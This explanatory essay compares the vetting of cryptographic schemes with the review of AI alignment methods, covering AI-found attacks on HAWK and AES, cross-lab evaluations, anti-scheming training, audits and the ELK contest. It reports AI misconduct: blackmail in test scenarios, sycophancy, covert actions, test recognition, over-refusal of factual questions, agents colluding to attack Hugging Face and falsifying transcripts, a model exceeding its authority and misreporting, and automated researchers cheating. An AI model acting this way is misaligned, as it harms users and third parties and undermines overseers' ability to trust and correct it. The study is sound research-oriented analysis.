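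Designers also learn from a contest what to repair. Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, asked the public on NIST's behalf to look for errors in specifications and security proofs as well as for attacks. In February, Le (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reported an attack that lowered the security of 8 of the 11 proposed versions of a signature scheme called SNOVA. SNOVA was still among the nine schemes NIST advanced in May, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). An attack doesn't have to disqualify a design if the designers can adjust the parameters with acceptable tradeoffs.

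### SIKE and Rainbow

Some designs survive several rounds and then fail. When NIST chose its first four post-quantum schemes in July 2022, it kept four others for further study, including SIKE, which lets two parties agree on a secret key by using maps between elliptic curves. The following month, news reports such as *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* described an attack that broke SIKE completely on an ordinary computer. The attack relied on a theorem known as "glue-and-split". A commenter on Schneier's post *SIKE Broken* (2022) claimed that some mathematicians had known how to do this since the late 1990s. If so, SIKE's reviewers didn't know of relevant mathematics that already existed.

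Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of the same contest, was also broken in 2022. Fluri and colleagues classify the attack as practical, though it takes too long to run in their tests.

NIST had not standardised either scheme, so the process worked. But SIKE had passed three rounds of review with a flaw that let anyone with a PC recover keys. Vetting can show only that capable people looked hard for an attack with the methods they had, not that none exists. That evidence is weaker if the design rests on mathematics that few of them know.

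### HAWK

NIST had reservations of this kind about HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A message in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on NIST's public forum, quotes the agency as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK would be gaining a better understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions". NIST still advanced HAWK to the third round of its contest for additional signature schemes, partly because the scheme was fast.

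In a two-dimensional version of HAWK, the secret key could be the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1). Adding and subtracting copies of them reaches every point of the plane with whole-number coordinates, and these points form a lattice. The public key gives only the vectors' squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3. An attacker only has to find a pair of whole-number vectors that gives the same three numbers, such as (1, 2) and (1, 1). The attacker's problem is similar in HAWK-512, but it has 1,024 dimensions, where trial and error is hopeless.

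In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the work at about 60 hours and $100,000, after HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the mathematics. The entries of the secret key are polynomials, and the attack uses an operation, written τ, that flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient. For HAWK-512 it works like this:

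1. Let B be the secret key, written as a matrix, and τ(B) the same key after the flip. The matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) records how they differ. The attacker does not know B, but he can use the public key to write down linear equations that V must satisfy.
2. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with 512 dimensions instead of 1,024, and V is one of its shortest vectors. He finds it by solving shortest-vector problems in at most 257 dimensions.
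3. From V he computes a key that signs messages as well as the original does, using a method that van Gent and Pulles had already published.

The designers' best attack also searched for short vectors, but in larger blocks of dimensions:

| Version | Block size in the designers' best attack | Largest dimension in the new attack | Earlier cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
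| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The figures for the two larger versions count the logic gates a computer would have to operate, while Anthropic gives the HAWK-256 figures as the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key. Anthropic's announcement said the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half. That is about right for the size of the search, but HAWK-512 loses only 42 of its 150 bits.

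HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers provided as a target for attackers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program is expected to recover one of its keys in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The program then signs a message with the key and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. Nobody can run the attack on the larger versions.

HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after the announcement, so reports from that week differ on whether it is still a candidate. The Hacker News first wrote that HAWK remained in the contest, then added an update on 29 July saying that the HAWK team had confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed, and had withdrawn the scheme. Doubling the parameters would restore its security but make it uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* also lists HAWK as withdrawn.

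The designers' confirmation is strong evidence, since they had good reason to look for a mistake. When it reported, The Hacker News had not found an independent rerun of the HAWK-256 attack. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which NIST's contestants could read two days after Anthropic's paper, supports the general approach. It uses a different method and reduces the dimension by less. Its attack on HAWK-512 would require solving shortest-vector problems in up to 385 dimensions, compared with 513 for the earlier method it improves and 257 for Anthropic's.

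The model built on a great deal of earlier work. Van Gent and Pulles had shown in 2025 that anyone who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice could halve HAWK's security bits, but they had not found one that an attacker could use. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent said that, looking back, only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The model worked through the existing literature and found the step that the specialists had missed, although the person supervising it was not a lattice specialist and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

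### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other result improves on a 2013 meet-in-the-middle attack on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. In this kind of attack, the attacker computes forwards from the plaintext and backwards from the ciphertext and looks for a match in a large precomputed table. At one step of the 2013 attack, the attacker had to guess a byte and look up all 256 possibilities. Mythos Preview found a fingerprint that is the same whatever the byte is, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, which offsets some of the speedup, but Anthropic estimates that, with other improvements, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster.

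The attack does not threaten anyone who uses AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), put the remaining work at 2^89 cipher operations. The attacker must also persuade the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 messages that the attacker chooses. At a billion messages a second, encrypting them would take more than a quadrillion years. The attack also does not work against the full ten rounds of the cipher.

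The result is also harder to check than the one on HAWK. Anthropic ran a complete attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For seven-round AES, it tested the parts separately and calculated the total. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. People also chose the target, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). The model's first answers ruled out any improvement on the existing attacks, and it later tried to switch to an easier cipher.

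### CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested AI models more systematically in July 2026. Their benchmark has 191 tasks, most of them taken from NIST's contests. The model gets a scheme's source code and must write a program that wins a security game. A separate machine holds the keys and answers only the queries the game allows. The program must then win again with fresh keys in an automatic check. If guessing would win the game half the time, the program has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which pure guessing would do about once in 800 attempts.

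The five models tested each broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes for which researchers had already published practical attacks. About 78 percent of each model's successes exploited the design, and the rest depended on weaknesses in the submitted code. The models may have remembered some of the published attacks instead of working them out. To test for this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose attack appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs. In this test, the attacker sees one secret used with many public values, and the task gets harder as the number of values falls. Some models found attacks of their own that worked with as few as 25 values, but none succeeded with 15.

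The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack, except for a few, such as Rainbow, whose known attacks run too slowly for the test. The models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength. Ten of these attacks exploited programming errors in the submitted code, and two exploited gaps in the specification. The other two exploited design flaws that seem not to have been published before.

SpoC, from NIST's lightweight cryptography contest, encrypts a message and protects it against alteration. Its internal state initially contains the key. SpoC normally scrambles this state before using it, but the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can request encryptions of an empty message and a one-block message, then combine the results to learn the whole state after a single scrambling. Because the scrambling is reversible,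 the attacker can run it backwards to recover the key. Two models found this attack independently. Although the contest was open, earlier public work had produced only attacks that worked on weakened versions or needed a great deal of data, and evidently no one had published what happens when SpoC encrypts an empty message.

KINDI, a post-quantum scheme for sending a secret key, has an error in its security proof. To protect such schemes, the receiver usually decrypts the incoming ciphertext, encrypts the result again, and rejects the ciphertext if the two versions differ. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time. Their proof that it was unnecessary relied on the claim that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key, but slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key. An attacker can gradually learn the receiver's secret by sending altered versions and seeing which ones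 still work.

### What years of survival are worth now

Cryptographers value years of survival because they suggest that skilled attackers have put a lot of effort into breaking a scheme, but the amount of effort varies widely. Green thinks that too few people have studied even the older public-key problems to rule out better attacks, and the newer ones have had even less attention. HAWK's two years of review were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because the successful attack combined techniques that specialists already knew.

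Designs that have been studied less than AES may be more vulnerable to attacks found by AI models. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can recover keys in under an hour for a 13-round version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices, but it has not yet released the details. The best published attack on that version took 2^86 steps. On seven-round AES, the most heavily studied of these targets, the same model improved the attack by a factor of a few hundred, which still left it far from practical. Surviving years of serious attacks is therefore still good evidence that a design is secure, but age alone is weaker evidence than before. Designers also benefit, since they can now have a model attack a new scheme for days before they submit it.

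Models can also help refute attacks that do not work. In June 2026, a team of researchers published an argument that HAWK's keys could be recovered in polynomial time, in which case larger keys would hardly have helped. The team said it had not yet tested its assumptions. Saarinen spent two days trying to implement the attack with the help of two commercial models. In the smallest case, one step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials. When he doubled the size, it failed in all 51 trials. He traced the failure to one of the team's assumptions, which Cong Ling, a team member, later accepted was invalid.

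Checking a result is still slow unless it is an attack that reviewers can run. Green warned that AI models are better at producing results that look right than results that are right, so experts may have to spend more time reviewing those results.

A model's failure to find an attack is also weak evidence that a design is strong. Fluri and colleagues tested five models on SIKE, and none broke it within the time allowed, although an attack that takes about an hour on a PC had been published four years earlier.

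## How private alignment methods are, and what review has found

Anyone who wants to attack a candidate in a NIST contest can download its complete specification. AI companies also publish descriptions of their alignment methods, but outsiders can rarely rebuild a method from its description.

### What the companies publish and what they keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long statements of how they want their models to behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Both companies also publish papers about training methods. One of OpenAI's methods is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read a written policy and reason about it before acting. The companies usually release a system card with each major new model, which reports the tests they ran and the problems they found.

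These documents let outsiders criticise a company's aims and its account of the results, but they don't contain enough information to train the same model. Neither company releases the training data for its main models or the reward models that score their answers during training. Neither publishes the full training recipe, which includes the order of the stages, the mix of data and the settings. OpenAI also restricts access to its models' raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

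*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36, and Anthropic met nearly every indicator that OpenAI met, plus some others.

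Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5.

The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens once people use their models. They reported many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, even though a model trained on the test questions may simply repeat memorized answers.

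The index covers topics from energy use to privacy, so it is only a rough guide to how secret alignment methods are. One directly relevant indicator covers whether a company discloses the instructions it gives the people who produce its training data. If a company trains a model on human judgments, those instructions help determine which behaviour the training rewards. The scores also predate the 2026 models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic. OpenAI submitted its own report, while the index team had to compile Anthropic's.

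A company can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without disclosing how it trained the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models, yet they averaged only 30 on the index. Outsiders can test such a model as much as they like, but they have to guess which part of the training caused a fault.

| Part of the work | How open it is | What an outsider can do with it |
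|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Model Spec | Open | Compare a model's behaviour with the stated aims |
| Papers on training methods | Published, but not reproducible on the companies' own models | Try the idea on another model |
| Test results in system cards | Published, often not reproducible | Read the scores and run similar tests on the public model |
| Some code and test sets | Open | Rerun the experiments |
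| OpenAI's raw chains of thought | Secret, apart from excerpts and access for invited reviewers | Study the published excerpts |
| Training data, reward models and full recipes for the main models | Secret | Nothing |

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that companies like Anthropic do a significant part of the field's work on alignment tests and publish it late or not at all. They thought this could create blind spots.

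### Two companies test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 to look for such blind spots. Each company relaxed some of the usual filters around its models so that the other could test the models themselves.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with two of its own models for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 started from 250 prompts, invented situations and played the user. Claude Opus 4 also scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

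Bowman and colleagues found that no model was egregiously misaligned, and judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do serious harm, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In the worst conversations, a model urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later.

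In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9 percent of samples and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour in its own models. It had written the scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind and had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini, so the rates for different models are not directly comparable.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were generally less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its training. On questions of fact, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. They therefore made few false statements, but the answers they did give were still often wrong.

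OpenAI also measured scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing something else. It ran 13 simulated situations 100 times each and averaged the rates. A model that schemes every time in one situation and never in the other twelve has the same average, 7.7 percent, as a model that schemes in 7.7 percent of runs in every situation. OpenAI therefore also counted the situations in which each model never or rarely schemed. Overall, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

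Each company had built its tests around its own models. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming situations by looking for failures in its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic's software handled tools, such as file access, in a way OpenAI's models were not designed for, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using these tools in about 6 percent of transcripts. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

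The exercise gave neither company the other's training data or recipe, and Anthropic could not run tests that required OpenAI's private reasoning text. The reviewers could therefore test the models but not examine the methods that produced them. The review also came after the models were on the market. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, though some tests covered areas it had not prioritised. If so, its internal reviewers had noticed much of what the outsiders found, but the released models still had those faults.

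### Training models not to scheme

The following month, OpenAI published *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes a test of a specific alignment method. OpenAI worked on it with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

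Researchers used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini on a written policy against scheming. The published version, which is abridged, has nine short rules that prohibit covert actions and require the model to report violations and to openly refuse any task it cannot do within the rules. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different people had built these environments separately from the training tasks, so the models could not do well just by repeating what they had practised.

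Covert actions by o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, and those by o4-mini fell from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent. In an internal OpenAI test with conversations that resemble real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. The tests use different scoring, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the improvement was much smaller in the conversations closest to ordinary use.

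A lower rate of covert actions could mean that the model has stopped scheming or that it has become better at hiding it. The results were also harder to interpret because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. A model took covert actions more often when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its chain of thought, and less often when they inserted such remarks. The anti-scheming training also made the models more likely to recognise a test.

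Suppose, as an invented example, that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test but does so 20 percent of the time when it does not. If it recognises 35 percent of the tests, the measured rate of covert action is 0.65 × 20 percent, or 13 percent. If training raises recognition to 98 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.02 × 20 percent, or 0.4 percent, even though the model still acts covertly 20 percent of the time when it does not recognise a test.

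Nobody has shown that this explains the whole improvement, and the test with realistic conversations suggests that some of it was real. But the thirtyfold reduction is not a reliable estimate of how much less the models would scheme in actual use. OpenAI raised this problem itself and said that rare but serious failures remained.

Apollo had better access than most outside reviewers. OpenAI let it read the raw chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, at a limited rate and for the duration of the project. But Apollo also built training environments, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The two organisations shared training and test data. A reader who has only the abridged rules and the public models cannot repeat the experiment.

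### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault and seeing whether the auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. The model was trained to exploit the biases of reward models, so it aimed for whatever would score well, whether or not people wanted it.

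VentureBeat reported that all three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Some of the teams used interpretability tools to look inside the model for signs of what it was computing. But according to the United Nations University, searching the training data by meaning sometimes gave similar results. Training data is also among the things companies disclose least.

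The experiment was small, with four teams and one model. Anthropic later built an open version of the model for other researchers to practise on, and testing that used only its inputs and outputs also failed to uncover its hidden objective. This supports the view that outsiders with only that access can miss a hidden objective, though the two models had similar objectives.

In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic tested a lightweight version of the audit it uses before releasing models. It gave the auditor three models that it had trained to sabotage the company, mixed with two harmless ones. The three sabotage models deleted data or damaged code during Anthropic's internal work but generally behaved normally elsewhere. Anthropic had not trained them to hide their behavior from auditors, so even a perfect result would not show whether the audit could catch a model that was trying to avoid detection.

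### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

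OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored. Many of them had tasks that the test's developers did not know were impossible. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work and joined in anyway.

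The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only one, but returned in early August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and again in mid-August because they had pointed out that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

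OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

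The investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, so the report is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's training produced this behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects such a full investigation to take weeks or months.

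### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own testers stopped a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its release. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had not always accurately reported its actions to users.

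The model had improved in other ways. It was less inclined to give up when a task got hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes tried to use external tools when that could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

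This is the clearest case here of internal review working as it should, because OpenAI dropped a planned product after its own staff found faults. But outsiders don't know the names of the two evaluations or the scores, so they cannot judge how far the model fell short or whether earlier models had only just passed.

### Automated alignment researchers

Companies have also begun to use AI models to invent alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

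The agents tried to reduce ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. They worked on one failure at a time in small open-weight models. Five agents shared their results as they worked. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

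Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, or standard tests, that contributed to the score. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each test. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, its score is the cube root of their product, or about 0.29, while an ordinary average would be 0.37. If it makes no progress on one of the tests, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by improving on some tests and ignoring the rest. Methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability did not count.

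The best-scoring methods for all ten failures also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool that tests for misbehaviour in simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had only one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores were noisy, it probably reflects luck as well as quality. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

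People chose the failures and benchmarks, but AI models did much of the judging. Fixed rules decided some scores, and language models graded free-form answers. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each run and confirmed suspected cheating afterwards. The agents were also versions of Claude Opus 4.8, so if the model tends to miss a certain kind of error, the agents and the checker may both miss it, much as Babbage and Gilbert both wrongly trusted the same cipher.

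The checks found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the model that approved their plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues cautioned that their agents made little effort to avoid detection.

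They also tried the approach on an early version of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of the company's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 created the training data. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It needed only about 2,400 training examples. The audit covered only those ten failures, so the result does not show that so little training could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

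Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, and the small models are open, so outsiders can repeat the main experiment. They cannot repeat the experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic has not released that version. The work also tests only ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, so a method that scores well on all of them can still miss others.

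### Who found the faults

The table lists the main faults described above. An invited reviewer is someone from another organisation whom the company gave permission or special access.

| Fault | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its actions | The company | Before release |
| Automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts | The company, using an AI monitor | During research |
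| A model had a deliberately planted objective | Three of the four teams in the company's own exercise | In a test model |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan serious harm | An invited reviewer, Anthropic | After release |
| o3 resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios | An invited reviewer, Anthropic | After release |
| Claude models refused up to 70 percent of factual questions | An invited reviewer, OpenAI | After release |
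| o3 and o4-mini took covert actions | The company and an invited reviewer, Apollo | After release |
| Anti-scheming training made models better at recognising tests | The company and an invited reviewer, Apollo | During research |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Events in use; invited investigators from METR and Redwood later examined them | During an internal test |
| Companies did not adequately disclose overlap between training data and tests | Independent outsiders, Wan and colleagues | After release |

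The only fault in the table that independent outsiders found concerns what companies disclose, not how a model behaves. That is partly because companies ran or arranged most of the reviews, so the table is weak evidence of how many faults outsiders could find with the same access. It probably also omits cases where a company found a fault, released the model anyway and never mentioned it.

The record resembles that of the secret ciphers in some ways. People were already using GPT-4o and the Claude models when reviewers from another company reported faults in them, just as millions were using A5/1 when outsiders first saw its design. Until then, customers in both cases had to rely largely on the designer's word. A bad test result differs from a broken cipher, though, because the companies never claimed their models would always behave well.

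NXP went to court to stop researchers from publishing, while OpenAI and Anthropic let a competitor test their models and published the results. Reviewers inside the two AI companies also found faults, and those reviewing GPT-6.1 Astra had enough influence to stop a release. Skipjack and the S-boxes of DES likewise show that skilled people inside an organisation can do valuable checking. Internal reviewers are less able to reassure outsiders, who can't see what they checked.

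AI companies can also keep their designs secret for longer than NXP could. Nohl and his colleagues could buy a transit card, dissolve it and photograph the chip without NXP's permission. The weights of Claude and of OpenAI's main models stay on servers that the companies control, and customers never receive the training data. Outsiders can query these models as much as the companies allow, but they can examine the models' internals only if the companies give them access.

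## Whether alignment has vetted building blocks

A programmer who gives up on a homemade cipher can use AES. AI companies also share several well-known alignment methods, but a method can be common without being vetted. The properties that make a cryptographic component trustworthy suggest seven questions to ask of an alignment method:

1. Does it come with a precise claim that some possible result would refute?
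2. Does the claim name an adversary and state what that adversary knows and can do? The adversary could be a user who wants to misuse the model, or the model itself.
3. Is there a proof, or a reduction to a problem that people have studied independently?
4. Do its users know the conditions under which it works?
5. Is there a public record of serious attempts to refute the claim?
6. Have independent groups reproduced the results?
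7. Is there a rule for combining it safely with other methods?

AES has no security reduction, so a method can be acceptable without one if its record of surviving attack is strong enough. The last question is included because WEP combined a respected cipher with an unsuitable checksum.

### Training on ratings and written rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well with a second model that predicts people's ratings. The most definite result anyone can expect from it is a higher score, and a model can also raise its score by exploiting the second model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the results.

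The researchers measured the problem on mathematics questions, where they could check the answers. They trained a model in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a weaker model, Flash Lite, in place of human raters. Flash Lite's scores kept rising during training, while the share of correct answers fell. Most real tasks have no answer key, so a developer would see only the rising scores and would not know when to stop training.

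Some companies also train models on a written constitution or specification. An AI judge can compare answers with the document's principles, which reduces the need for human ratings, but the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. These documents set out aims but do not include predictions of how often a model will meet them or what pressure will make it stop. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. Four cases are not enough to establish a failure rate, and they cannot refute a predicted rate because these documents do not give one.

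Deliberative alignment has a narrower aim, which makes it easier to test. But OpenAI's anti-scheming training results don't cover a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, thinks all training on behaviour has this weakness. *returning to arc* (2026) argues that penalising bad behaviour may produce a model that tries harder to avoid the penalty. Such a model would behave well wherever its developers could catch it misbehaving, so passing more tests of the same kind would not show that it shares their aims.

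Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He was recruiting for ARC's alternative in the same post, though he gave ARC only about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He also expects methods that try to shape what a model learns from training to succeed or fail together, which would make combining them less useful to a company. Two methods that each had a 20 percent chance of failing would both fail 4 percent of the time if their failures were independent. If they failed for the same reason, that figure would be 20 percent, and the second method would add nothing.

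### Interpretability tools

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for looking inside a model. It is a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a report from a Google DeepMind team that got negative results using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and then gave them lower priority. Publishing such results is good practice, and cryptographers rely on it. But the tools still come with no claim such as "this will reveal any hidden objective in a model of this size". In Anthropic's exercise with a planted objective, searching the training data sometimes worked as well as looking inside the model.

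The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a stronger kind of explanation, one that predicts a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Christiano points out that he can measure how many random mathematics problems GPT-5.6 solves by giving it the problems, but nobody can calculate that number by analysing the network. ARC and the company AIcrowd have turned a small part of this problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants try to improve on ARC's algorithms for making estimates about randomly generated neural networks. Anyone can check an estimate of a network's average output by running the network many times, so the contest has a definite target, which most alignment work lacks. However, these networks are untrained, and the methods may not work on trained ones.

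### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's earlier contest, in 2022, is the closest alignment has come to a public cipher contest. Entrants proposed ways to get a model to report what it knows, a problem ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

In ARC's main example, a camera films a diamond, and an AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the predictor's internal state may reflect that the diamond is gone. An honest reporter would then answer no, but a reporter that had learned to give the answer a person watching the video would give would say yes. The trainers can reward only answers they know to be correct, and in those cases the two reporters agree, so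 training could produce either one.

ARC treats the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce false answers to simple questions, even though the predictor has the information to answer them correctly. The breaker need not show that the situation is likely, just as a cryptanalyst need not show that anyone would carry out an attack.

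The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the known counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for an especially promising new strategy. Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Nobody won the top prize, but the contest drew 197 proposals in total and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to *ELK prize results*.

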